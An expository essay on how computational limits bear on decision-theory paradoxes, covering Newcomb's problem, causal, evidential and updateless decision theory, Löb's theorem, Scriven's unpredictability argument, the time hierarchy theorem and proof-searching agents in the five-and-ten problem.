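# Computational limits and the paradoxes of decision theory

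## Unlimited reasoners, limited reasoners and what counts as a paradox

Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a person, a firm or a computer program, should choose among acts whose results are uncertain. Several of its best-known paradoxes concern agents who can predict their own choices, or whose choices others can predict. Philosophers usually state these paradoxes for ideal reasoners, who have unlimited time and know every logical and mathematical truth. Real reasoners, and anyone who tries to predict them, have limited time and memory. The paradoxes may therefore result from the idealization and disappear for any reasoner that could exist. Alternatively, limited reasoners may face the same problems or different ones.

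### Newcomb's problem and three theories of choice

Newcomb's problem is the most famous of these cases. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and Nozick (1969) brought it into philosophy in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. The chooser faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing, and may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that the chooser would take that box alone. The chooser knows all of this.

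| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

One argument supports taking both boxes, because nothing the chooser does now can alter the opaque box, and in either column of the table taking both pays $1,000 more. Another argument supports taking only the opaque box, because the predictor is nearly always right, so people who take one box nearly always leave with $1 million and people who take both nearly always leave with $1,000.

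Causal decision theory (CDT) supports the first argument. Under CDT, an agent should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value, which is the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. If q is the chooser's probability that the million is in the box, one-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, so two-boxing is better whatever q is. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should choose the act with the highest expected value, calculated on the assumption that the agent performs it. Here the act is evidence about what is in the box. If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time about one-boxers and two-boxers alike, the expected value of one-boxing is 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000, and that of two-boxing is 0.01 × $1,001,000 plus 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000.

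One-boxers point out that they end up richer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the usual reply that the problem is unusual and happens to reward irrationality, and that a one-boxer who gets the million would still have had $1,000 more by taking both boxes. Howard Sobel defended this position even for a predictor who is certain to be right. A causal theorist can also accept that it is rational to develop a disposition to one-box before the predictor makes a forecast, and still think the act itself is a mistake.

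Updateless decision theory (UDT) moves the whole decision back to that earlier point. The agent chooses the best plan for how to act on each possible observation, judging plans before taking the observations into account. Wei Dai proposed the theory in 2009, in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, by asking what follows if an agent's program returns one output instead of another. One purely mathematical consequence is that any other program that calls the agent's program as a subroutine receives the same output. A predictor might forecast by running the agent's program. If the program returns "one box", the predictor's copy does too, and the payoff is $1,000,000. If it returns "both", the payoff is $1,000. A UDT agent therefore takes one box, without assuming that the choice causes anything in the past. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out a later version as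 a two-step algorithm. It computes the expected utility of every possible mapping from inputs to outputs before looking at any input, then applies the best mapping to whatever input arrives.

EDT and UDT agree about Newcomb's problem but disagree about another of Dai's examples, counterfactual mugging. A predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would have paid on heads. CDT and EDT both refuse to pay, because an agent who reasons from having seen heads has nothing to gain by paying. UDT pays because it evaluates the plan from before the toss, when paying on heads has an expected value of $4,950 (half of $10,000 minus half of $100).

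The agent in Dai's proposal does not know every mathematical truth, so it cannot be certain what follows from its output. Dai assumed a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that supplies probabilities instead, and left its workings as an open problem.

### Logical omniscience and a bet on pi

Dai was doing without the idealization called logical omniscience, in which a reasoner knows every logical and mathematical truth, including the outputs of all programs. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka identified the difficulty in formal theories of knowledge in 1962. Most such theories treat an agent who knows some facts as knowing everything that follows from them, which no real person does. As the computer scientist Scott Aaronson remarks in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), one can know the rules of chess without knowing whether White has a forced win. Aaronson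 also discusses an example from Robert Stalnaker. Many people can quickly confirm that 43 × 37 = 1591, since (40 + 3)(40 − 3) is 1600 − 9. They may well be stuck if asked for the prime factors of 1591, although the two answers have the same content.

Decision theory inherits this assumption through its use of probability, because the standard rules give every logical truth a probability of 1. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, illustrate the problem with a choice between two options. One pays the value of the 10^100th binary digit of pi, which is either 0 or 1. The other pays 0.6 for certain. Under Bayesian decision theory, the reasoner should calculate the digit, then take the bet if it is 1 and the sure payment if it is 0. That calculation is probably out of reach, and the theory has no rule for a reasoner who cannot do it. If no feasible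 method predicts such digits better than a coin toss, the bet is worth about 0.5, so the sure payment seems clearly the sensible choice. But a reasoner who gives this digit a probability of one half breaks the standard rules, since the digit is a matter of mathematics and an ideal reasoner would assign 0 or 1.

In 1967, the statistician Leonard Savage used a bet on a remote digit of pi to show a difficulty for his own theory of personal probability. To comply fully with the theory, the bettor would have to compute the digit, even if computing it cost more than the prize.

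The ideal reasoner in the usual statement of a paradox can do things that no computer could, however fast. A finite calculation can settle any single digit of pi, but no amount of computing time would make a reasoner logically omniscient about arithmetic as a whole. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, consider probability assignments that give every truth of arithmetic a probability of 1, and prove that no formula of arithmetic can define one. Such a formula could be used to define the set of true sentences, which Alfred Tarski had shown to be impossible within arithmetic. Arithmetic can define anything that a program can compute, so no program can compute these probabilities, however much time it has. They also try a weaker framework based on provability instead of truth, in which the probabilities are definable but still not computable.

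### What a budget limits

A resource bound, or budget, is a fixed limit on the time, memory or proof length that a reasoner may use. A limit on running time caps the number of elementary steps. Theorists often care less about the exact cap than about how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem. As a rough test of feasibility, they ask whether it grows no faster than some fixed power of that size ("polynomial time").

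A machine with n bits of memory can store only 2^n different contents, which limits how many situations it can tell apart. It can still run for a very long time before it has to stop or repeat itself. In game theory, the memory limit is often a cap on the number of internal states of a simple machine, which then cannot keep a full record of earlier moves.

Under a limit on proof length, a proof of the required statement either exists within the budget or does not, as *Math for AI safety* (2026) puts it in a survey for mathematicians. An agent facing an unfamiliar program, however, may want some graded confidence before it has a proof. Proof length also differs from running time. Checking a proof of a given length is quick, but finding one by trying every string of symbols up to that length takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with the length.

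These limits all differ from a lack of information. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, contrasts tomorrow's rain, which nobody has yet observed, with statements whose truth already follows from what the reasoner knows. The digit of pi is of the second kind, so further observation will not help the reasoner find it. In Newcomb's problem, lacking information and lacking time are easy to confuse. A chooser lacks information about the opaque box if they have never seen the predictor's program, but lacks only time if they have the program and all its inputs and cannot finish running it.

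As MacFie also points out, a budget does not constrain the answer to a single question, because some program already has the right answer built in. A program that prints "1" and a program that prints "0" are both tiny and fast, and one of them gives the 10^100th binary digit of pi correctly. A time limit only constrains a method that has to answer a whole family of questions, such as the digit at every position that is a power of two. Aaronson says something similar about knowledge. Knowing how to factor means having a method that answers all questions of that kind in a reasonable time, and a person can have a fast method for multiplying without having one for factoring. A related formal idea in logic is "algorithmic knowledge", in which an agent knows a statement if its algorithm returns "Yes" to a query about it. It is one of four responses to omniscience that Joseph Halpern and Riccardo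 Pucella compare in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*.

### Proofs about proofs

Some agents that decision theorists study choose by searching for proofs, often in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. A proof is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so a program can check it mechanically. Numbers can encode the run of a program, so "this program outputs 1" can be written as a statement of arithmetic. Numbers can also encode formulas and proofs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* explains that "P is provable" then becomes the claim that some number codes a correct proof of the formula with P's number. This claim is also a statement of arithmetic, which Peano arithmetic may or may not prove.

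In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked what follows about a sentence that asserts its own provability. Martin Löb answered three years later with a more general result. Löb's theorem states that if a system such as Peano arithmetic proves "if P is provable, then P", it proves P. This is surprising because everything that Peano arithmetic proves about the whole numbers is true, so "if P is provable, then P" is true for every such P. Yet Peano arithmetic proves that sentence only when it also proves P. For example, a consistent system of this kind does not prove "0 = 1", so it cannot prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" either. This means it cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

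The argument for Löb's theorem uses a self-referential sentence S, which amounts to "if S is provable, then P". Suppose that Peano arithmetic proves "if P is provable, then P". The system can then reason as follows:

1. Suppose S is provable. Then it is also provable that S is provable, since checking a proof is itself a piece of arithmetic. P follows from those two together, so P is provable.
2. If P is provable, then P. So if S is provable, then P.
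3. Step 2 is exactly what S states, so this reasoning proves S.
4. Since S now has a proof, "S is provable" has one as well. With step 2, that gives P.

This kind of self-reference arises naturally for an agent that acts on proofs. Its program may guarantee that it cooperates if there is a proof that it will. If the proof system can prove that guarantee, then by Löb's theorem it can also prove that the agent cooperates. The theorem needs more careful handling when proof length is capped, because a proof may exist but be too long for the agent to find.

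### Contradictions, conflicts and losses

Writers on decision theory use the word "paradox" for at least three kinds of trouble, and a limit on computation need not affect them all in the same way. The most severe is a contradiction, where the assumptions of a problem cannot all be true. Oesterheld and colleagues give a simple example, the Simplified Adversarial Offer. One option pays 1/2 for certain. The other pays 1 if the agent's own program chooses the sure option on this very problem, and 0 otherwise. A logically omniscient, deterministic agent that always picks the better option would know which one it will pick. If it knows it will pick the sure option, then the other option pays 1, so it picks that instead. If it knows it will pick the other option, then that option pays 0, so it picks the sure one. Either way the agent does not do what it knew it would do, so no such agent can exist.

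Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe a related failure that does not amount to a contradiction. EDT evaluates an act by conditional probability, which requires dividing by the probability of the act. If an agent is certain that it won't take the act, it divides zero by zero, and the act's value is undefined.

In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the payoffs, forecast and choice are consistent, and the paradox is a conflict between two arguments that each look good. The same conflict arises when two identical deterministic programs play a Prisoner's Dilemma. In the version in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), each program gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. If p is the probability that the other program cooperates, the expected payoff under CDT is 2p for cooperating and 2p +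 1 for defecting, so CDT recommends defecting for every p. But the programs are certain to make the same choice, and each gets twice as much if both cooperate as if both defect.

In the remaining sense, a paradox is a case in which somebody who knows that an agent follows its theory faithfully can predictably take its money. Soares and Fallenstein construct such a case against EDT. A program that trades shares assigns a 0.4 percent chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the program perfectly finds out whether the scandal is real. The researcher may then send the program a message that explains the scheme and asks for $100 million, but only if there is no scandal and the program will pay, or there is a scandal and the program will refuse. An evidential reasoner that receives the message treats paying as evidence that there is no scandal, so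 it expects to lose $100 million if it pays and $150 million if it refuses. It therefore pays. Such a program loses $100 million in 99.6 percent of cases and $150 million in the rest, an average of $100.2 million. A program that refuses loses money only when the scandal is real, an average of $0.6 million.

A program that follows CDT refuses that demand but gives in to a different one. In this case, the researcher can release a computer virus that will cost both sides at least $150 million unless the program pays $100 million within a day. Once the virus is out, paying has better effects than refusing, so the program pays. The researcher releases the virus only when confident of payment, so a program sure to refuse would never have faced the demand. A defender of CDT can reply, as in Newcomb's problem, that paying was the right act in bad circumstances, but the program still loses $100 million.

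One can test whether a paradox depends on unlimited reasoning by changing only the computational budget and seeing whether the contradiction, conflict or loss remains. The payoffs, the order of events and everyone's starting information stay the same. In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, the contradiction disappears, because it requires an agent that knows its own choice while still choosing, and an agent without the time to work that out lacks this knowledge. Such an agent can exist without contradiction, though it may choose badly.

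The dilemma of the twins, however, survives if both programs are limited to a thousand steps. They are still the same program with the same output, so both arguments still apply. If only one program is limited, the outputs may differ. The blackmail cases depend on a researcher who can work out what the program will do, so the researcher's computing budget matters as well as the program's. Newcomb's problem also involves two budgets. A smaller budget may make the predictor less accurate, and a larger one may let the chooser work out the forecast before deciding.

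## Predictors and choosers that may run out of time

### Doing the opposite of the forecast

Suppose a program P forecasts how other programs will answer a question with two possible answers, 0 and 1. Anyone who has the text of P can write a chooser C that works in two steps:

1. Run P on the question "What will C answer?"
2. If P returns 0, answer 1. If P returns 1, answer 0.

C can refer to itself because a standard construction lets a program obtain its own text. P cannot be right about C, since C answers the opposite of whatever P returns. This is a diagonal argument, like the one Alan Turing used in 1936 to prove that no program can work out, for every program, whether that program will ever stop. P can avoid a mistake only by never returning a forecast, in which case C waits at step 1 forever and never answers.

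C has to compute the forecast before it can reverse it. Ismael, in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, discusses a simpler device, which acts against any prediction revealed to it. It needs almost no computing power, since it only reads one digit and displays the other. Ismael argues that such a device is physically possible even in a deterministic universe, and asks what would happen if Laplace's imagined intelligence, which knows the position and momentum of every particle, had to reveal its prediction to the device. More computing power would not help. Even if the intelligence knows that announcing 0 will make the device display 1, it still has to announce one of the two digits, and either will be wrong.

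Takács, in an article on the same paradox, concludes that determinism contradicts itself, but that seems too strong. A bystander who tells the device nothing can calculate both the digit the intelligence will announce and the digit the device will display afterwards. Determinism requires that the outcome follow from earlier facts, as it does here, but not that somebody inside the situation can correctly announce it.

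In Newcomb's problem, the predictor doesn't announce its forecast and the box is opaque, so a chooser who wants to know the forecast has to work it out, which takes time.

### Why no ideal agent can face the adversarial offer

The Simplified Adversarial Offer of Oesterheld and colleagues builds the same reversal into an agent's payoffs. The agent chooses between S, which always pays 1/2, and T, which pays 1 only if the agent's program chooses S. The contradiction depends on three assumptions. The program is deterministic, so it has exactly one output, S or T. The agent is logically omniscient, so it knows that output and therefore what T pays. And the agent always takes the option it knows to pay more, which is T if the output is S, and S if the output is T.

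Giving up any one of them restores consistency. An agent that does not always optimize could take S even though it knows that T yields 1. No deterministic program can do better, since one that took T would get 0.

A budget removes the assumption of omniscience. Suppose the agent runs out of time before it can work out its own output, and gives a probability of q to the output being S. T then seems to be worth q. If q is above 1/2, the agent takes T and gets nothing. If q is below 1/2, it takes S and gets 1/2. In both cases the agent does what it thought it was less likely to do. (An agent that faces the offer repeatedly can learn to take the sure half.)

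An agent that is uncertain about its own choice can still face problems of this kind. Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, describes a case with n closed boxes and a predictor who knows the probability the chooser assigns to picking each box. The predictor puts a prize in the first box to which the chooser assigns a probability of 1/n or less. Such a box always exists because the probabilities add up to 1. The chooser knows this rule, so it knows where the prize is, but it assigns at most a 1/n probability to choosing that box. With ten boxes, it is at least 90 percent sure that it will pick a box it knows to be empty.

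Hoang treats the part of an agent that forms beliefs and the part that decides as separate systems, and the result concerns what the first expects of the second. The result would seem absurd for a single mind, which would surely take the prize. If the deciding part reliably picked the prize, the beliefs about it would be badly wrong, so an agent in this position either chooses badly or badly mispredicts itself. To set the trap, the predictor must have enough time to work out the chooser's probabilities.

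### Scriven's case for unpredictable people

Philosophers argued about diagonal choosers before decision theorists did. Scriven's *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965) starts from predictions that become false once people hear them. A forecaster can normally avoid this by keeping the forecast secret, but Scriven argued that secrecy is not always enough, because the subject may be able to repeat the forecaster's reasoning.

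The argument has a predictor, a chooser and a body of information from which the predictor infers the choice. This information includes general laws as well as data about the chooser. Scriven assumes the following:

1. The chooser is rational, has at least two alternatives and can take any of them.
2. The chooser wants to prove the predictor wrong, and wants this more than any advantage that one alternative has over another. Scriven calls such a chooser "contrapredictive".
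3. The chooser knows what information the predictor has, and can work out everything it implies about the choice before having to choose.

Suppose the information correctly implies that the chooser will take a particular alternative. By the third assumption, the chooser finds out what the information implies, and by the other two, the chooser takes something else. The prediction is then false, which contradicts the supposition. So either the information contains a falsehood or it implies no prediction, and a rational predictor cannot correctly infer the choice from it.

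Scriven concluded that people's behavior can be unpredictable in principle even if everything they do has a cause. An observer could explain a choice afterwards without having been able to predict it. He compared this result with Gödel's theorem. A stronger formal system can prove more, but there is always another statement it cannot prove. Similarly, learning more about a contrarian makes new predictions possible and rules out others.

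Scriven argued that a third person watching the predictor and the chooser could predict the choice only if the chooser did not also want to foil the third person, or did not know what that person knew. But he conceded that a chooser with n alternatives can prove at most n − 1 predictors wrong. With two alternatives, a chooser who proves one predictor wrong proves a predictor with the opposite forecast right.

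### Lewis and Richardson on who can finish

The third assumption says that the chooser has enough time, and the argument also needs a predictor with enough time, which Scriven did not state. In 1966, a year after the article, Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, argued that the two requirements may be impossible to meet together. Their reply has these steps:

1. A failed prediction shows that a choice is unpredictable in principle only if the predictor did as well as anyone could. The predictor therefore needs perfect data, perfect reliability and enough calculation.
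2. The chooser needs the same three things, or there is no guarantee that the chooser will reproduce the prediction.
3. Both can have perfect data and reliability. But how much calculation is enough for the predictor depends on how much the chooser does, and how much is enough for the chooser depends on how much the predictor does.
4. Scriven therefore needs some pair of amounts at which each party can finish, given what the other has. Lewis and Richardson call this the Compatibility Premise.
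5. There is no reason to accept that premise, and the fact that it leads to Scriven's conclusion is a good reason to reject it.

A simple case shows why the premise fails. Suppose each party works by running through the other's reasoning step by step. The predictor then needs more steps than the chooser, and the chooser needs more steps than the predictor, which is impossible. A shortcut would not help the predictor, because if both parties finished, the chooser would do the opposite of what was forecast. The forecast would then be wrong, contradicting the assumption that the predictor had enough time to make a valid one.

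| | Chooser finishes | Chooser runs out of time |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor finishes | Cannot happen, if the Compatibility Premise is false | The prediction is correct |
| Predictor runs out of time | The predictor can only guess, and the chooser does the opposite | One guess against another |

Lewis and Richardson agree with Scriven that the predictor gains nothing by making a prediction and then reversing it, a strategy people often suggest. However many times the predictor reverses the prediction, a chooser with enough time reproduces the final one.

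They also explain why the premise is easy to miss. Against any given chooser, some predictor could in principle do enough calculation, and against any given predictor, some chooser could. "Both can do enough" may mean only this, or it may mean that both can do enough against each other. Scriven's conclusion follows only from the second meaning.

Scriven might instead suppose a chooser with no limit, who puts off choosing until the calculation is complete. Lewis and Richardson accept that this chooser would be unpredictable, but deny that such a chooser is possible. If a chooser can be unlimited, so can a predictor, and neither will stop before finishing. If either finished, the other eventually could too, and the Compatibility Premise would be true. If the premise is false, both calculate forever. A chooser's limit may be as high as we like, but endless calculation is impossible even in principle.

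I. J. Good's and others' later disputes aside, the reply leaves part of Scriven's argument intact.

Good, a British statistician, treated the contest between predictor and chooser in 1971 as a question of which one computes faster. Lewis and Richardson accept that for every possible predictor there is some possible chooser it cannot predict. They reject the stronger claim that there is a single possible chooser that no possible predictor could predict.

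### The time hierarchy theorem

The time hierarchy theorem makes the difference between these two claims exact. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published it in 1965, the year of Scriven's article. It compares two time limits, f(n) and g(n), for inputs of length n. Roughly, if g(n) grows faster than f(n) × log f(n), there are yes-or-no problems that some program can solve within g(n) steps but no program can solve within f(n) steps.

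The proof is a diagonal argument with a time limit. A chooser D receives the text of a program as input and runs the program on that text for up to g(n) steps, where n is the length of the text. If the program answers in time, D returns the opposite answer, and otherwise it returns 0. Suppose a predictor Q forecasts D's answer to every input within f(n) steps. If D receives the text of Q, with enough meaningless padding to make n large, the larger limit g(n) gives D enough steps to finish running Q. D then returns the opposite of Q's forecast for that input, so the forecast is wrong.

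The single chooser D does this to every predictor with the time limit f(n). But D itself always stops after roughly g(n) steps, so a predictor with about g(n) × log g(n) steps, times a constant, can run D to see what it does. For instance, a predictor might have n² steps and a chooser n³. For an input of length 1,000, the predictor has a million steps and the chooser has a billion. Some predictor with a few tens of billions of steps, times a constant, would predict this chooser correctly every time.

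So for every time limit, some chooser defeats all predictors that run within it, but for every chooser with a time limit, some predictor always predicts it correctly. Scriven's conclusion requires a single chooser that defeats predictors whatever their time limit, and no chooser that is sure to stop can do that.

The theorem implies less about a single decision, because a predictor may guess correctly or happen to have the right answer built in. Even over many decisions, the theorem guarantees mistakes only on certain inputs, such as padded copies of the predictor's own text, and these may be rare. A chooser who has the program of one particular predictor can make it wrong every time by running it on the case at hand and doing the opposite of what it forecasts. Otherwise, a predictor with too little time to be perfect may still be right very often, and Newcomb's problem does not require a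 perfect predictor.

### How accurate Newcomb's predictor has to be

The arithmetic of EDT does not support the view that Newcomb's problem needs a superhuman predictor and disappears if the predictor has ordinary limits. A commenter on Aaronson's blog post *Dude, it’s like you read my mind* took roughly this view, holding that any predictor with normal resource bounds would make two-boxing the solution.

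Let a be the probability that the predictor is right, whichever choice the chooser makes. Someone who takes one box finds the million with probability a. Someone who takes both finds it with probability 1 − a, and gets the extra $1,000 in any case. EDT therefore recommends one box when

a × 1,000,000 > (1 − a) × 1,000,000 + 1,000.

Moving the terms containing *a* to the left gives 2*a* × 1,000,000 > 1,001,000, so *a* must be greater than 0.5005. Coelho (2025), in *Against Newcomb*, quotes the same threshold from the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez.

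| Accuracy | EDT's value of one box | EDT's value of both boxes | CDT's advantage for both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | $500,000 | $501,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.5005 | $500,500 | $500,500 | $1,000 |
| 0.51 | $510,000 | $491,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.60 | $600,000 | $401,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.90 | $900,000 | $101,000 | $1,000 |

CDT recommends taking both boxes at any accuracy, including 1. The two theories therefore disagree whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 0.5005, which is barely better than a coin toss. Reducing the predictor's computation ends the disagreement only if its accuracy falls below that threshold, where both theories recommend taking both boxes.

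The threshold is this low because the opaque box may hold a thousand times as much as the transparent one. In general, the threshold is 1/2 plus half the ratio of the small prize to the large one. With $100,000 in the transparent box, the predictor must be right more than 55 percent of the time, and with $500,000, more than 75 percent. A limited predictor could easily fall short of 75 percent, so the tempting thought has some merit for payoffs like these.

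High overall accuracy can also be misleading. Suppose 90 percent of people take one box, and a predictor, without computing anything, always predicts one box. It is right 90 percent of the time, but it fills the opaque box for everybody, so the choice is no evidence about what is inside. When accuracy differs between one-boxers and two-boxers, EDT recommends one-boxing only if the two accuracies add up to more than 1.001. For this predictor they add up to 1 + 0 = 1, which is slightly too low.

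A chooser who knows only the record would also struggle to detect a predictor whose accuracy is near the threshold. When accuracy is close to one half, the standard error of the observed success rate falls to 0.0005 only after about a million games. An accuracy of 60 percent can be detected much sooner, because the standard error is about 0.05 after 100 games.

Methods that take little computation, and don't simulate anyone's brain, may well predict choices correctly at least 60 percent of the time. Hoang suggests that a philosopher who has put the problem to generations of students might be very good at predicting what current students will say.

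Aaronson's reason for taking one box depends on a powerful predictor. You could base your choice on anything in your mind, such as whether some words you remember from childhood contain an odd number of letters. To predict your choice reliably even then, the predictor must be able to predict everything about you that might affect it. Aaronson counts a simulation that detailed as another copy of you. You can't tell whether you are the original or the copy inside the predictor, and the copy's choice determines whether the million is in the box, so you should take one box.

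Another commenter replied that if this solution became famous, the predictor would only need to check whether a person knew and accepted it. This weaker predictor might still be accurate enough for EDT to recommend one box, but it would involve no copy of the chooser, so Aaronson's reason for taking one box would no longer apply. UDT's usual argument for one-boxing has a similar limit, because it requires the forecast to depend on the output of the chooser's program.

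### Choosers who toss coins

Choosers with little time can also avoid prediction by choosing at random. Scriven considered this for a contrarian with n alternatives. If the contrarian picks at random, the predictor still has a 1/n chance of being right. Working out the forecast and avoiding it removes that chance, so it is worth u/n more than picking at random, where u is the value of surprising the predictor. This gain is half of u with two alternatives and one percent of u with a hundred. If the calculation takes a lot of time or effort, picking at random may be better.

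Scriven thought that a contrarian could falsify statistical forecasts as well. If the predictor expects the chooser to pick from the first half of the list r percent of the time, the chooser can do so 100 − r percent of the time. (This recipe fails when r is 50, and the chooser then has to use some other rate.)

In Newcomb's problem, tossing a coin does not help. Aaronson supposes that the chooser takes one box with probability p, and that the predictor knows p and puts the million in the box with the same probability, independently of how the toss comes out. There are three ways to win something:

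- The chooser takes one box and it is full, which has probability p² and pays $1,000,000.
- The chooser takes both and the opaque box is full, which has probability p(1 − p) and pays $1,001,000.
- The chooser takes both and the opaque box is empty, which has probability (1 − p)² and pays $1,000.

The expected payoff simplifies to 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p). It is highest when p is 1, so the best policy is to take one box for certain. Deciding by a fair coin flip makes the predictor wrong half the time but also cuts the chooser's expected payoff to $500,500.

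The causal argument still applies. Once the predictor has acted, the opaque box is full with some fixed probability q. If the chooser takes only that box with probability p, the expected payoff is 1,000,000q + 1,000(1 − p), which is highest when p is 0. Nozick had already excluded coin tosses by stipulating that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it expects the chooser to randomize. Aaronson's version shows that the conflict remains without that rule.

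Randomizing has more effect on the Simplified Adversarial Offer. Suppose the agent's program takes the sure option with probability p, and T's payoff depends on a separate run of the program with fresh coin tosses. T is then worth p. If p is 1/2, both options are worth 1/2, so an agent that knows its own probabilities perfectly has no reason to change them, and the contradiction disappears. But the agent can earn more by taking the sure option three quarters of the time, which gives an expected payoff of 3/4 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 3/4, or 9/16. T is then worth more than the sure option, so an agent judging each act separately would want to take T every time. The best policy therefore conflicts with the best act, much as it does in Newcomb's problem.

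### How the predictor predicts and what it knows

Pollock (2010), in *A resource-bounded agent addresses the newcomb problem*, argues that the standard arguments for taking one box and for taking two both raise relevant considerations but are incomplete, and that attempts to complete them rely on incorrect principles of rational choice. He argues that considering how the predictor makes its prediction, which a single figure for accuracy leaves out, gives a more complete argument, and that this argument supports a form of CDT. The paper was part of a larger project, which Pollock's *Publications* (2013), an annotated list of his work, describes as a theory of decision for agents with real cognitive limits. He held that subjective probability makes no sense for such agents, and based their decisions on objective probabilities of a causal kind.

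A predictor's method might matter even to someone who accepts EDT. Suppose two predictors are each right 90 percent of the time. One bases its forecast on a questionnaire that the chooser filled in last week, and the other runs a copy of the chooser's program. A chooser who remembers the questionnaire and knows how the first predictor scores it can already tell what is in the box, so the choice provides no further evidence, and EDT recommends taking both boxes. A chooser facing the second predictor has no such answers to remember.

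Hoang works out how much more the predictor has to know than the chooser. The predictor starts with the same prior probabilities as the chooser, has all the chooser's data and probably more, and updates correctly. It calculates a probability w that the chooser will take one box, then fills the opaque box with that probability. The chooser does not know w. Let p be the chooser's own probability of taking one box, and v the variance of w as the chooser sees it, which measures how far the predictor's extra data might move its forecast.

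The derivation is short. The average of w must equal p, because the chooser expects better-informed probabilities to agree on average with its own. The probability that the chooser takes one box and finds it full is the average of w², which is p² + v. Dividing by p gives the probability that the box is full if the chooser takes one box, p + v/p. The same method gives p − v/(1 − p) if the chooser takes both. The difference between the two is v/(p(1 − p)), and the expected gain from one-boxing is this difference times the large prize. Hoang's agent compares acts by expected value conditional on each act, as in EDT, so it prefers one box exactly when

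(small prize) / (large prize) ≤ v / (p(1 − p)).

With the standard payoffs, the left side is 0.001. If the chooser thinks the two choices equally likely (p = 1/2), then v must be at least 0.00025, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points. A predictor that typically ends up near 48 or 52 percent instead of 50 is enough. At the minimum v, the box is full for a one-boxer with probability 0.5005, which is the same threshold as before.

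If the predictor has the same data as the chooser, v is zero and the chooser prefers both boxes as long as both prizes are worth something. Giving the predictor more data can only increase v. As the predictor approaches certainty about every choice, v approaches p(1 − p), and in the limit the chooser prefers one box whenever the opaque box can hold more than the transparent one. The same predictor can therefore give one person a reason to take one box, but not someone who knows everything the predictor knows.

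This analysis measures data but not computing time. Hoang leaves the consequences of computational limits for Newcomb's problem open, but extra time can probably substitute for extra data. If the predictor has time to run the chooser's program to the end and the chooser does not, the forecast contains something the chooser doesn't yet know, even if both started with the same information. A chooser with more time than the predictor can work out the forecast before choosing, and in some versions of the problem this leaves it poorer.

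## Agents that choose by searching for proofs

A program that has its own source code and that of the program that sets its payoff can treat a decision as a mathematical problem. It searches for proofs of sentences such as "if I take one box, I get $1,000,000" and acts on the proven sentence with the highest payoff. Dai's UDT relies on working out what follows from an agent's output, but Dai left this to an unspecified "mathematical intuition". The programmer Vladimir Slepnev replaced that intuition with a proof search, which made UDT an explicit algorithm.

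Call the agent's program A and the world's program U. U runs A, perhaps several times, and returns a payoff. The simplest proof-based agent works like this:

1. For each act a, search for a proof of "if A returns a, then U returns u", for some payoff u.
2. Return the act with the highest proved payoff.

In Newcomb's problem, the text of U is enough to prove that taking one box pays $1,000,000 and taking both pays $1,000, so the agent should take one box. Soares and Fallenstein point out that nobody has to tell the agent which parts of the world depend on its choice, because a proof about the payoff must already account for every copy of the agent.

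The weak point is how these agents interpret "if". In logic, "if P, then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. A deterministic program returns only one act, so for any other act, every sentence that begins "if A returns this act" is true, whatever comes next. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, remarks that by this standard a different choice would have caused Santa to appear. Such sentences are often provable as well as true, since Peano arithmetic can prove the result of any program that halts.

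### Five dollars or ten

In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. U returns 5 if A returns 5, and 10 if A returns 10. Demski and Garrabrant give the problem to this agent:

1. For a fixed time, search for proofs of sentences of the form "if A = 5 then U = x, and if A = 10 then U = y", where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10.
2. If a proof turns up in which x is greater than y, return 5.
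3. Otherwise, return 10.

One would expect the search to find no reason to prefer $5. But if the agent searches for long enough, it always takes the $5. Let P be the sentence "if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0". The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose P is provable. The agent finds a proof of it, with x = 5 and y = 0, and returns 5.
2. U then returns 5, so the first half of P is true.
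3. A does not return 10, so "if A = 10 then U = 0" is true as well.
4. Both halves hold, so if P is provable, P is true.
5. These steps only trace what two short programs do, so Peano arithmetic can carry them out. It proves "if P is provable, then P".
6. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves P. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

This is a spurious proof. It contains no logical error, and P is true, but the part of P about the $10 bill is true only because the agent does not take that bill. Neither further thought nor experience helps, since the agent already has a valid proof and never takes the $10 to see what happens.

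By a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, the argument also applies to agents with a finite budget, as long as the search is long enough to reach the proof of P. An agent that gives up earlier finds no proof and takes the $10 by default. It ends up with more money by computing less, but only because its designers happened to choose the better bill as the default.

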